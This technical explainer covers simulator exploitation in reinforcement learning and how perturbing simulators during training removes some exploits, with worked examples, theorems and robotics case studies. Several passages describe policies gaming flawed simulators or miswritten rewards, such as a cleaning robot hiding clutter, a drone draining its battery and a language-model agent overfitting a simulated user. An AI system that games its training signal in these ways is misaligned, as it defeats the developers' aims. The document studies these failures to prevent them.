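# Training policies under bounded simulator perturbations to prevent simulator exploitation

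## What it means for a policy to exploit its simulator

Engineers often train robots, vehicles and other control systems in a simulator, a program that stands in for the real system, because real trials are slow and break hardware. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the system observes into an action. Every simulator has errors, and a policy can score well because of one of them, in which case the score does not carry over to the real system. This failure is called simulator exploitation, or model exploitation in some papers. One defence is to vary the simulator within stated bounds during training, so behaviour that relies on a narrow modelling error no longer scores well. The problem is an old one in robotics, where Nick Jakobi asked in the 1990s which features of a simulator a controller may rely on, and most of the evidence about this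 defence still comes from that field.

### Policy, simulator and return

The training method is reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward at each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The usual mathematical description of the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, J. When the sensors give only part of the state, or a noisy version of it, the description also needs an observation model and becomes a partially observable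 Markov decision process.

A simulator replaces the real transition rule and observation model with its own, and its parameters fall into three groups. Dynamics parameters determine how the world moves, such as masses, friction and contact stiffness. Observation parameters determine what the policy senses, such as camera noise or calibration error. Execution parameters determine how a chosen action is carried out, such as delay, motor strength and dropped commands. The nominal simulator sets every parameter to its best single estimate.

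Mismatches occur in all of these groups. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of grasping with robot hands, notes that simulations often give the policy exact object poses and joint angles, which a real system has to estimate despite occlusions and changing light. It also found that simulated motors omit much of the behavior of real ones, so the same command produces different forces in simulation and reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out that few simulators model how a battery's voltage sags under load, which reduces the robot's torque just when it accelerates hard.

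Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real decision process. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected returns in the two processes. A crude simulator can still produce a policy that transfers, provided the policy copes with the differences. Exploitation produces the opposite combination, a small reality gap with a large performance gap.

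### Why optimisation finds errors in its own favour

An error in the simulator does harm only when someone uses the simulator to choose between policies. Suppose an engineer has two candidate policies. The cautious one earns a return of 10 both in simulation and on the real system. The other depends on a sliding contact that the simulator models badly. It earns 9 on the real system, but its simulated return is either 12 or 6, with equal probability, depending on the engineer's friction estimate. These average to 9, so the error is unbiased.

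The engineer keeps whichever policy scores higher. Half the time the sliding policy wins with 12, and half the time the cautious one wins with 10. The winning score averages 11, although neither policy can earn more than 10. Whenever the sliding policy wins, the engineer deploys the worse policy, whose score is 3 too high.

More candidates make this worse. With ten policies like the sliding one and independent errors, the chance that at least one scores 12 is 1 − (1/2)^10, about 99.9%, so the cautious policy almost never wins. A reinforcement-learning run compares far more than ten candidates.

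Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias, and they build on results from the optimisation literature of the 1990s. Let ξ stand for the parameters of one simulator, a random draw from some distribution, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return in that simulator of the policy with weights θ. Write J(θ) for the average over the whole distribution and Ĵₙ(θ) for the average over n simulators actually drawn. The bias is

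b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0.

In any draw of simulators, the highest score among all policies is at least the score of any particular policy θ. Averaging over draws preserves the inequality, so E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ), where the equality holds because the errors are unbiased. This is true of every θ, including the best one, so E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ max J. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The bias vanishes only if the policy that is best on average also scores highest in practically every draw.

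Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected bias never grows as n increases. In the example above, averaging the sliding policy's score over two independent friction estimates cuts the bias from 1 to 0.5, and adding a third estimate cuts it to 0.25. Their own example is a catapult that shoots its passenger straight up on either Mars or Venus. The policy sets the spring to keep the flight low without knowing which planet it is on. With 30 sampled planets, the simulated optimum still looked on average about 0.91 m better than the best result any policy can achieve.

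The word "unbiased" needs qualification because the inequality compares the simulated score with the average over the distribution of simulators, and includes the real system only as one more draw from that distribution. If every variant shares a mistake, such as treating a flexible object as rigid, averaging over more variants does not remove it.

A policy can also exploit a simulator's errors through its influence on which states the system visits. Developers usually judge a learned simulator by its average prediction error on recorded data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) notes that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. The average then has little bearing on the return. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*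 (Singh, 2026) reports a related problem with simulators for a four-legged robot. One simulator predicted the test physics one step ahead more accurately than the published model did, but produced no policy that could walk.

### A definition in terms of ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by the order of policies instead of the size of the error. Take a fixed task, a set of policies, and two transition rules T and T′, say the real one and the simulated one. The pair is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

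J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In words, π is better in reality and π′ is better in the simulator. A simulator that inflates every return by the same amount is not exploitable, because the ranking of policies stays the same. A simulator with tiny errors can be exploitable if those errors reverse the order of two policies whose real returns are nearly equal. The definition requires only that such a pair exist in the policy set, whether or not training finds it.

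The main theorem applies when the policy set contains an open region, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in action probabilities. Every pair of transition rules is then exploitable except in two degenerate cases: all policies earn the same return under one of the rules, or the two rules rank all policies in the same order.

The proof treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the return under each transition rule has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Where the two gradients point in different directions, some small step raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, and the policies before and after that step are the inverted pair. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open region, the paper shows that the two rules must rank all policies in the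 same order. Return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in one region extends to all policies.

Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the result also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies. A short finite list of policies offers no general guarantee either, though the paper's counterexample is mild. It consists of three policies that rank in the same order under every possible transition rule, so no modelling error can change their ranking.

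The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which robots do not have, and the paper leaves continuous and partially observed tasks to later work. The theorem also does not cover a policy network with fewer weights than the task has free action probabilities, because the policies such a network can represent do not fill an open region. Even where the theorem applies, an inversion may be too small to matter. The result still shows that greater accuracy does not make a simulator safe to optimise against unless the simulator ranks all the policies correctly.

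### How far ahead a slightly wrong simulator can be trusted

The same paper therefore adds a tolerance ε. A pair of transition rules is ε-exploitable if some policy is better than another by more than ε under one rule and worse by more than ε under the other. This failure is avoidable as long as the policy does not look too far ahead.

Two quantities settle how far. The effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that still count. The model error δ is the largest total variation distance between the two rules: for any state and action, they may disagree by at most δ about the probability of any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a result of Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, limits the difference between any policy's two returns to

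B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

An ε-exploitable pair needs two such differences that add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible while B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the first bracket is 2, the square root is √400 = 20, and H = 22/2 = 11. So if the simulator's transition probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point, no inversion larger than 1 can occur at effective horizons of up to 11 steps, or γ up to about 0.91. The maximum possible return at an 11-step horizon is 11. The robot in Singh's audit receives 50 commands a second, so 11 steps last 0.22 seconds.

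Longer horizons require a smaller δ. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and limiting inversions to 1 would require δ of about 0.0001. Allowing inversions of up to 10, a tenth of the maximum return, raises the allowed δ only to about 0.0011.

The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the paper constructs a pair of transition rules that reaches it, but the largest inversion for a typical pair can be much smaller. In two exploitable three-state examples with γ = 0.9, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, against guaranteed limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The pair with the larger model error (0.81 against 0.64) had the smaller inversion, so the size of the error was a poor guide to how exploitable the simulator was.

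The formula is also poorly suited to ordinary physics simulators because total variation distance ignores how close two outcomes are. If a deterministic simulator puts a robot's foot one millimetre away from where it really lands, δ equals 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The formula shows how errors compound with the horizon, but it is of little use for certifying a particular robot simulator.

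### Driving policies that swerve too well

*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost et al., September 2026) describes a case of exploitation in PufferDrive, a driving simulator used in research, with scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset of recorded traffic. Its vehicles follow the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and ignores tyre slip. Every tenth of a second, the policy picks one of 7 × 13 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. Nothing ties one choice to the next, so the policy can go from full braking to full throttle in a single step.

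The team trained policies on 80,000 scenarios for 2 billion steps, with three random seeds and a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. They tested the policies on 10,000 held-out scenarios of 9.1 seconds each. They then retrained with limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The "aggressive" limits come from the extremes of observed human driving, and the "normal" limits from what seated passengers tolerate. One version clipped forbidden commands to the nearest permitted ones, while an adaptive version spread the whole grid of choices over the permitted range at every step.

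| Limits on the actions | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive envelope, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive envelope, adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal envelope, adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The unconstrained policies broke the aggressive limits on more than a quarter of their driving steps, mostly through sideways jerk. Peak jerk exceeded its limit by 4513%, and peak acceleration exceeded its limit by 93%. These spikes came just before sharp turns and collisions. When policies were held within the aggressive limits, the collision rate was about 3.4 times as high. Timid driving does not explain the increase, because the adaptive policies spent about 74% of their steps in the aggressive band of forward acceleration and braking.

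The difference may not be entirely an artefact. The constrained policies learned with a different set of actions, which may have been harder to learn with. The envelope describes what people do and accept, so a real car could exceed it to some extent in an emergency, and part of the advantage may be real. Nobody drove the policies on a road. But the bicycle model tracks real vehicles closely at the moderate sideways accelerations of everyday driving, and the unconstrained policies did much of their evading outside that range. Some of the 0.48% very likely comes from manoeuvres that no car could perform.

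### Exploitation and wrongly specified rewards

A policy can also disappoint because its reward function measures the wrong thing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which could hide things in the wrong cabinets. More accurate simulated physics would not help, since hiding clutter works just as well in a real kitchen.

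Researchers can tell the two failures apart by running the policy on the real system and scoring it with the same reward function. If the score drops, the simulator was wrong. If the score holds but people are still unhappy with the behaviour, the reward was wrong, and varying masses, sensor noise or delays during training will not fix it.

Simulator exploitation and reward hacking are closely related mathematically. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking by an inverted pair of policies, using two reward functions in one environment. The 2026 definition of exploitation uses two transition rules and one reward function instead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. For a given inverted pair, the conversion keeps the real transition rule and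 adds a second reward function, which rewards each state and action according to how much more often the inferior policy visits it than the better policy does. The inferior policy then scores higher under the second reward function, as it did in the faulty simulator.

The translation fails in the other direction. Suppose one reward function gives reward for pressing a left-hand button and another for pressing a right-hand one, whatever the state. The two functions rank a left-pressing policy and a right-pressing policy in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But the return depends only on which buttons are pressed, so no error in the transition rule can change the order of any two policies.

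Real cases do not always fit a single category, and Dharna and colleagues describe their own categories, which include gamed training signals and broken environment constraints, as somewhat overlapping. The driving policies are a mixed case. Their reward did not include comfort, so a violent swerve that a real car could execute would score just as well on the road, and the fault would lie in the reward. A swerve beyond the grip of the tyres or the speed of the steering motor would not achieve its simulated score on the road, so it would be simulator exploitation. Telling the two kinds of swerve apart would require the tyre and actuator limits of a real car, which the bicycle model leaves out.

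## Why perturbing the simulator during training removes some exploits and leaves others

Jakobi worked in evolutionary robotics, which develops robot controllers with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores a population of controllers, recombines and mutates the best, and repeats this for many generations. One run can need hundreds of thousands of test drives, which is very slow on a real robot. One group spent 65 hours evolving simple collision avoidance on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot. Simulation is faster, but Matarić and Cliff had argued in 1996 that an accurate simulator of a complex robot would be too slow to run or too laborious to build. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, replied that a crude simulator is good enough if the controller relies only on the parts that match reality.

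### Which features a controller may rely on

Jakobi first asks the designer to list the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. He calls this list the base set. Everything else in the simulator is an artefact of its construction, with values that the program needs to run but that have no counterpart in reality.

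Artefacts can be hard to spot. Suppose a designer knows that a light sensor pointed at a dark wall returns a value between 0 and 13. That range belongs to the base set. But the program has to produce specific values, and it might return 7 every time or scatter values over the whole range. Either pattern is an artefact unless the real sensor behaves the same way.

A controller's score is its average over several trials. A controller can depend on an artefact that stays the same in every trial and still score well. If the artefact changes from trial to trial, that controller fails in some of them, so its average falls below that of a controller that ignores the artefact. Selection then favours controllers that use only the base set. If the simulator modelled the base set perfectly, such a controller would also work on the real robot, because everything it depends on would be the same there.

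No simulator models the base set perfectly, so Jakobi adds a second condition, that the controller must tolerate errors in it. He varies the base set from trial to trial too, but less than the artefacts, which must vary enough to be useless to the controller, because the base set has to stay useful. Its variation should roughly cover the designer's uncertainty. If it goes much further, no controller will manage the task. Jakobi argues that a controller meeting both conditions will transfer, meaning that the real robot will reliably do its job even if it moves differently from the simulated one.

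The perturbations have to vary between trials. If the noise has the same statistical properties in every trial, controllers can learn to depend on it, as they did in an experiment that Jakobi and two colleagues published in 1995.

Jakobi hypothesises that with this method it does not matter how inaccurate the simulator is. The method's weak point is the designer's list of artefacts, because any artefact the designer overlooks stays constant throughout training, and a controller can use it as freely as before. Jakobi also admits that the variants of an artefact may share a feature, but he expects it to be much easier for evolution to produce controllers that ignore the artefact than controllers that discover that feature.

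### Tests on two robots

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drives up the stem of the T, a lamp shines on it from the left or the right. At the junction it has to turn towards the side where the lamp was, so the controller must store which side that was after the light is gone.

The simulator had about 300 lines of code and contained no maze. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they give the same readings as in a straight corridor. The simulated robot travelled down one corridor, then the program turned it by 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi treated the readings from that stretch of wall as an artefact and made them high, low or random in different trials. He also varied the corridor width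 (13 to 23 cm), the length of the first corridor (40 to 60 cm), the length of the lit stretch (2 to 12 cm) and the starting angle (up to 22.5 degrees either way). For the base set, he varied the response of the infrared sensors and gave the wheels a different drift in each trial.

Each controller's score was its average over ten trials. Evolution took about 1,000 generations, or four hours on a workstation, and would have taken more than 17 months on the robot. Jakobi then copied one of the evolved networks to a real Khepera. The robot completed the task in all 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths, one of which (11 cm) was narrower than any in training.

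The second robot was a camera that a gantry moved around a black arena as if it were a small wheeled vehicle. It had to drive to a white paper triangle rather than the white square beside it. Jakobi's colleagues at Sussex had evolved controllers for this task on the real hardware. Those controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely when lamps above the arena flashed on and off at different rates, which is the condition Jakobi used for his test.

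His simulator again took very little from reality. The base set contained only how the robot moves and two ranges of pixel values, 0 to 13 for walls and 14 to 15 for paper shapes. Within those ranges, the values changed over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in the rest. Pixels showing the floor or ceiling could take any value, so they were useless to a controller. Because the real mirror was warped and the drive belts were loose, Jakobi also varied the viewing angle, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum.

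One evolved network reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. In three of the five failures, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn and ran out of time. In another, Jakobi was standing in front of the lamps. The variation made evolution harder. He started with the type of network from the hardware experiments, but repeated runs produced no controller that scored reliably, so he had to switch to a different design.

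These are strong results for such crude simulators. But Jakobi tested only one network on each robot and reports no comparison with controllers evolved in the same simulators without the variation, so it is unclear how much the variation contributed. For his next robot, an eight-legged one described in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), he evolved walking controllers without it. The simulator was accurate only for proper walking, but only proper walking could earn the top score, so the best controllers stayed within the accurate part. He reports that they worked on the real robot but gives no measurements.

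In robotics, domain randomisation now means training a policy on randomly drawn simulator variants to maximise its average return. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) hypothesised that enough variety in simulation lets a network work in reality without further training. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), robot-arm policies trained without randomisation performed perfectly in the simulator and failed on the real robot. When the team varied textures and lighting but kept the camera's viewpoint fixed, performance still dropped severely on all but one task.

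### How much perturbation removes a narrow exploit

The simulator variants allowed in training form the perturbation set, and the size of that set is the perturbation budget. An example shows how large the budget has to be. Suppose a simulator's only uncertain parameter is floor friction, and the real friction is 5% above the nominal estimate. A policy that doesn't exploit the simulator gets a return of 10 at any friction. An exploiting policy gets 15 if the friction is within 2% of nominal and 0 otherwise, so it gets 0 on the real floor. Training on the nominal simulator selects the exploiting policy because its return is higher there.

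Now let the simulator draw the friction afresh for each episode, uniformly from a range of plus or minus d around nominal, with d at least 2%. The exploit pays in a fraction 2%/d of the episodes, so its average return is

15 × 2% / d.

At d = 3%, the exploit's average score is 10, the same as the honest policy's, and at any larger d it is lower. At d = 5%, it is 6. If training instead judges each policy by its worst variant, the exploit scores 0 as soon as d exceeds 2%. Setting d slightly above 3% therefore removes the exploit under either criterion, even though the real friction is 5% away from the simulator's and so outside the training range.

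More generally, suppose an exploit earns E within ±w of nominal and nothing outside that band, while an honest policy earns H. The exploit's average return falls below the honest policy's once the perturbation budget d exceeds w × E/H, so an exploit with a higher reward requires a larger budget. If the exploit earned 100 in the same 2% band, its average return would stay higher up to d = 20%, but worst-case training would still reject it just above 2%.

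Exploits that need precise values of several parameters disappear at smaller perturbations. If this exploit needed both friction and mass to be within 2% of nominal, and training varied the two independently, it would work in only (2%/d)² of the episodes. It would stop being the better strategy once d exceeded about 2.45%.

Perturbation penalises any behaviour that is sensitive to the parameter, including behaviour that would work in reality. If the real friction were exactly nominal, the return of 15 would be genuine, and training with d = 5% would lower it by 5 points. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes domain randomisation as a form of regularisation, which keeps a learner from fitting one simulator too closely. Like other regularisation, it can reduce performance.

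*GzDRL* (2026) reports a similar reversal for policies trained to balance a pole on a simulated quadrotor. One policy was trained with fixed parameters, and another with mass, inertia and motor response times that changed by up to 10% every ten episodes. The fixed-parameter policy scored higher during training, about 428 against 398. But on 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, it averaged 440, while the other policy averaged 643. Scores varied widely between episodes, and the test was also a simulation, so the gain on a real quadrotor could be quite different.

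Language-model agents can also fit a simulator too closely. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained an agent with a second language model playing the user. When the simulated user ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's wording nearly predictable, the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than with a more varied user, but its actual competence declined. The agent trained with the varied user stayed robust. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) uses a simulated search engine whose results are cleaner than those of the live web. An agent can learn to trust the top results without checking them, so the developers randomise the results during training.

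### Exploits that survive the perturbation

Removing a broader exploit takes a much larger perturbation budget. Suppose an exploit earns 15 whenever the friction is within 20% of nominal, and the real friction is 25% away from nominal. The honest policy earns 10 in every case. The table compares this exploit with the narrow one.

| Budget d | Narrow exploit, average | Narrow exploit, worst case | Broad exploit, average | Broad exploit, worst case |
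|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 3% | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |

With a budget of 10%, the broad exploit works in every variant, so neither criterion rejects it. At 25%, the perturbation set includes the real friction, but the exploit still averages 12, so average-return training selects it. The exploit loses on this criterion only when the budget d exceeds 30%. Average-return training can therefore keep an exploit even when the perturbation set contains the real system.

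A policy with memory can also keep a narrow exploit. Suppose it infers the friction from its first few steps, uses the exploit when the friction is inside the 2% band, and behaves normally otherwise. At d = 5% it averages 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12, and its average stays above 10 at any budget. The exploit is harmless in this example because the policy would detect that the real floor's friction is outside the band and earn 10. It becomes dangerous if the policy misjudges the friction.

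If an exploit does not depend on the perturbed parameter, no perturbation budget will remove it. Suppose the simulator lets a robot's foot sink into the floor and gain energy as it comes out, at any friction. A policy that uses this exploit scores 15 in every variant, so its average and worst-case scores are both 15 however widely training varies the friction. Removing the exploit would require changing the contact model.

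An effect missing from every simulator variant can hurt a policy even when there is no exploit. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid policy learned to walk in a simulator without joint stiffness. Varying the simulator's ordinary body parameters could not reproduce the effect of stiffness, and the team instead used a neural network to disturb the joint torques during training. At a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, the policy walked at 0.83 m/s in the nominal simulator but at 0.36 m/s with joint stiffness added. A policy trained with ordinary parameter randomisation did worse in the test with added stiffness.

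Sometimes the missing effect is a failure, such as a fall. Singh found that the recordings used to train several learned simulators of a four-legged robot contained 10,000 rows and no falls. In simulators that used a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 predicted episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics engine. Randomly perturbing such a simulator is unlikely to produce the missing falls, because its data contain no examples of them.

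The shared error does not have to be large. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a task with a safety limit in which all the simulators can be arbitrarily close to the real system, but each slightly understates the safety cost of the most rewarding action. Domain randomisation therefore picks that action, however it weights the simulators, and the policy breaks the limit on the real system.

### Training with perturbations and testing with them

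In the friction example, testing the finished policy in perturbed simulators would expose the narrow exploit, whose return drops from 15 to 6 at d = 5%. But if the engineer then retrained on the nominal simulator, training would again favour a policy that earns 15 over one that earns 10. If the simulator is perturbed during training, the low returns outside the 2% band enter the policy updates and make the exploiting actions less likely, provided that the algorithm also discovers the honest alternative.

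Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used both steps on a four-legged robot. They trained a first policy without randomisation, then changed one physics parameter at a time, without further training, to find the range in which that policy still worked. A language model then chose which parameters to randomise and how widely, within those limits, and the team trained 16 new policies. On a real 5-metre track with a target speed of 2 m/s, these policies averaged 1.66 m/s, against 1.21 m/s for training without randomisation. The choice of ranges mattered a lot, since policies trained with ranges drawn at random within the same limits averaged 0.98 m/s, which was slower than training without randomisation.

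Repeated testing can become a kind of training. Suppose the engineer trains twenty policies on a nominal simulator with many parameters. Each policy finds a narrow exploit like the one above, but each exploit depends on a different parameter. The engineer tests all twenty on the same five variants, drawn with d = 5%, and keeps the policy with the highest average.

For any one exploit, each variant has a 40% chance of falling inside the 2% band. The exploit beats the honest return of 10 if at least four of the five variants fall inside it, which has a probability of about 8.7%. The chance that at least one of the twenty policies beats 10 is then about 84%. The engineer has selected a policy for its luck on those five variants, and its score is too high for the same reason the best score on a nominal simulator is too high. A trustworthy final test needs variants that the engineer did not use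 to choose the policy.

Selection of this kind is also a weak substitute for perturbed training, because it can only choose among the policies that nominal training produced, and all twenty may exploit the simulator.

### Why a wrong reward survives

Perturbation removes an exploit by making its return unreliable. If the reward function favours the wrong behaviour, that behaviour can earn its reward in every variant of the simulator. Jakobi explicitly assumes a correct scoring rule. In his T-maze task, the score was the distance travelled plus a bonus of 100 for turning towards the side where the lamp had been. If he had given the bonus for any turn, a controller that always turned left could have earned it at every corridor width and sensor setting. That controller would have transferred to the real robot and still ignored the lamp.

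*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone, rewarded for network coverage, that hovers near users while its battery drains dangerously. Training with varied wind or drone mass would still reward this behavior as long as the reward ignored the battery. The work recommends recording the real task measures separately from the training reward, so that developers notice when the two diverge.

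The two-button example from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is an extreme case because the dynamics have no effect on the return. If the simulator gives a higher reward for the wrong button, no perturbation of the dynamics will train the policy to press the right one, whether training maximizes the average or the worst-case return.

Ma and colleagues' walking experiments show the separate effects of changing the reward and changing the simulator. When the policy was trained without randomisation, on a reward designed without considering safety, the real robot did not walk at all. Asking the language model to include safety terms in the reward, still without randomisation, brought the robot to 1.21 m/s. This change may also have removed some simulator exploitation, since Ma and colleagues note that policies can often raise their simulated scores by over-exerting the motors.

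Perturbation can still remove a behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, by accident, if the behaviour requires precise conditions. The cleaning robot with the visible-clutter reward might learn to stack things in a camera's blind spot. Varying the camera's position in training could keep this from increasing the robot's reward, but it would not stop the robot from hiding the clutter in the wrong cabinet.

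## Choosing which parts of the simulator to perturb

Training won't remove an exploit if it varies the wrong parts of the simulator, so an engineer has to choose which parts to vary. A simulated robot arm can have dozens of adjustable parameters, and it also depends on assumptions that no parameter controls. Varying everything may make the policy too cautious, and it slows training. Peng, Pinto and colleagues report in *Generalizing from simulation* that dynamics randomisation slowed training by a factor of three.

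### Repair, forbid or perturb

The procedure starts with a written list of what the simulator assumes. Parameter values, such as a floor friction of 0.8, are easy to find. The list also needs to include effects the simulator leaves out, such as motor delay, joint flex, and lost commands. These are easy to overlook because they have no entry in a configuration file.

The engineer then marks the assumptions that err in the policy's favour. Most omissions do, because they remove a difficulty that the real system has. Whether an error in a parameter value helps the policy depends on the behaviour. Too much simulated friction helps a robot that pushes off hard, while too little helps one that slides an object into place.

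The one-parameter-at-a-time test that Ma and colleagues used to limit their ranges can also help in choosing which parameters to perturb, because it shows how wrong each assumption can be before the policy fails. This margin needs to be compared with an estimate of the real error. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reports such tests for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, using policies trained without randomisation. In simulation, these policies stayed upright with delays of up to about 17 ms, while the real robot's delay is usually below 4 ms. They also carried an extra 9 kg at a trot and 20 kg at a pace, while the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is usually within 5% of the true value. Both margins were well above the likely error, and the policies walked on the real robot without adaptation.

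The criterion here, staying upright for ten seconds, is too lenient for finding exploits because a policy can lose most of its return without falling. Recording the return at each setting is more informative, since a sharp drop close to the nominal value suggests a narrow exploit. Changing one assumption at a time also misses failures that occur only when two assumptions are wrong at once.

Each marked assumption then gets a treatment. The table gives some invented but typical cases.

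| Assumption in the simulator | Behaviour that profits | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The table is 2 cm lower than the real one | Fast sweeps just above the surface | Measure the table and correct the model |
| Feet gain energy by sinking into the floor | Stamping gaits | Correct the contact model, or end the episode when a foot sinks too far |
| Motors can reverse at once | Rapid switching between extreme commands | Limit how fast commands may change |
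| Commands take effect at once | Corrections at the last moment | Perturb the delay |
| The object's position is known exactly | Grasps with a millimetre to spare | Perturb the reading |

Repairing the simulator makes sense when someone can easily measure how the real system behaves, and a good repair can make perturbation unnecessary. *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization* (2020) first matched a simulated robot arm's dynamics to the real arm's, then trained a policy without randomisation to insert a peg into a hole. This policy learned faster and more reliably than a randomised one, and seemed to transfer at least as well.

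Forbidding a behaviour is the better choice when the simulator is wrong only about things the task does not need. The acceleration and jerk limits in the driving study were one such ban. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* ended a training episode whenever any part of the robot except its feet made contact, and its reward penalised landing forces above 1,100 N and feet that came down faster than 1.5 m/s. These rules keep the policy away from violent impacts, where simulated contact is hard to trust. They also exclude any legitimate behaviour beyond the limits, and a policy may settle right at those limits.

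Perturbation is for the remaining quantities, which the task cannot avoid and which either change in use or cannot be measured precisely. These nearly always include friction, delay and sensor noise.

### Where a disturbance enters the equations

Lutter, Belousov and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies*, separate disturbances by the place where they enter the simulator. They write the undisturbed system as

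ẋ = a(x; θ) + B(x; θ) u.

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the action and θ the list of physical parameters. The term a describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes how strongly the action moves it. An adversary, an opponent that picks disturbances to lower the return, can add a term ξ in four places:

- state: ẋ = a(x; θ) + B(x; θ) u + ξₓ
- action: ẋ = a(x; θ) + B(x; θ)(u + ξᵤ)
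- observation: ẋ = a(x + ξₒ; θ) + B(x + ξₒ; θ) u
- model parameters: ẋ = a(x; θ + ξ_θ) + B(x; θ + ξ_θ) u

The state adversary represents physical effects that the simulator leaves out, the action adversary represents imperfect motors, and the observation adversary represents imperfect sensors. The model adversary shifts parameters such as masses. For the observation adversary, Lutter and colleagues shift the state inside the equations and treat this as equivalent to changing the sensor reading. In a simulator, changing only the reading that the policy receives is simpler. Random perturbations can be applied in the same four places as adversarial ones.

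A large enough state disturbance could in principle replace perturbations to the other parts of the simulator. Lutter and colleagues decided against using one large set of allowed disturbances because it would lose the structure of the simulator's errors and make the policy too conservative.

Suppose a cart has a mass of 1 kg, give or take 10%, and a motor that pushes with up to 10 N. At full force the nominal acceleration is 10 m/s², and a mass of 0.9 kg raises it to 11.1 m/s², so a state disturbance that covers this error must be allowed to reach 1.1 m/s². But a wrong mass has no effect when the motor is off, and it makes the cart respond too strongly or too weakly for the whole run. The disturbance can push a cart that should be standing still, and it can reverse direction at every step. A policy trained to withstand such pushes gives up performance to guard against errors that a wrong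 mass cannot cause.

Separate sets can still be used together. Lutter and colleagues note that all four adversaries can act at once, each within its own limit.

### Quantities to perturb in each group

**Dynamics.** For a robot with joint angles q, the equation of motion is

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ,

where M holds the masses and inertias, C the forces that depend on speed, G gravity, τ_contact the effect of touching things and τ the motor torques. Scaling one link's mass changes M, C and G together, as it would on a real robot. Friction enters through the contact term. An outside force f adds J(q)ᵀf on the right, where the matrix J(q)ᵀ converts the force into joint torques.

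*Sequential Dexterity* (2023), on robot hands that carry out several manipulation steps in a row, multiplies an object's mass and friction by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 but changes its size by only 5%. The humanoid study's ordinary randomisation multiplies link masses and ground friction by 0.6 to 1.4, shifts each link's centre of mass by up to 3 cm and adds random pushes. Randomising geometry can matter more than randomising dynamics, as *Learning Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation with a Torque-Controlled Hand* (2022) found for a hand that manipulates a cube by touch alone.

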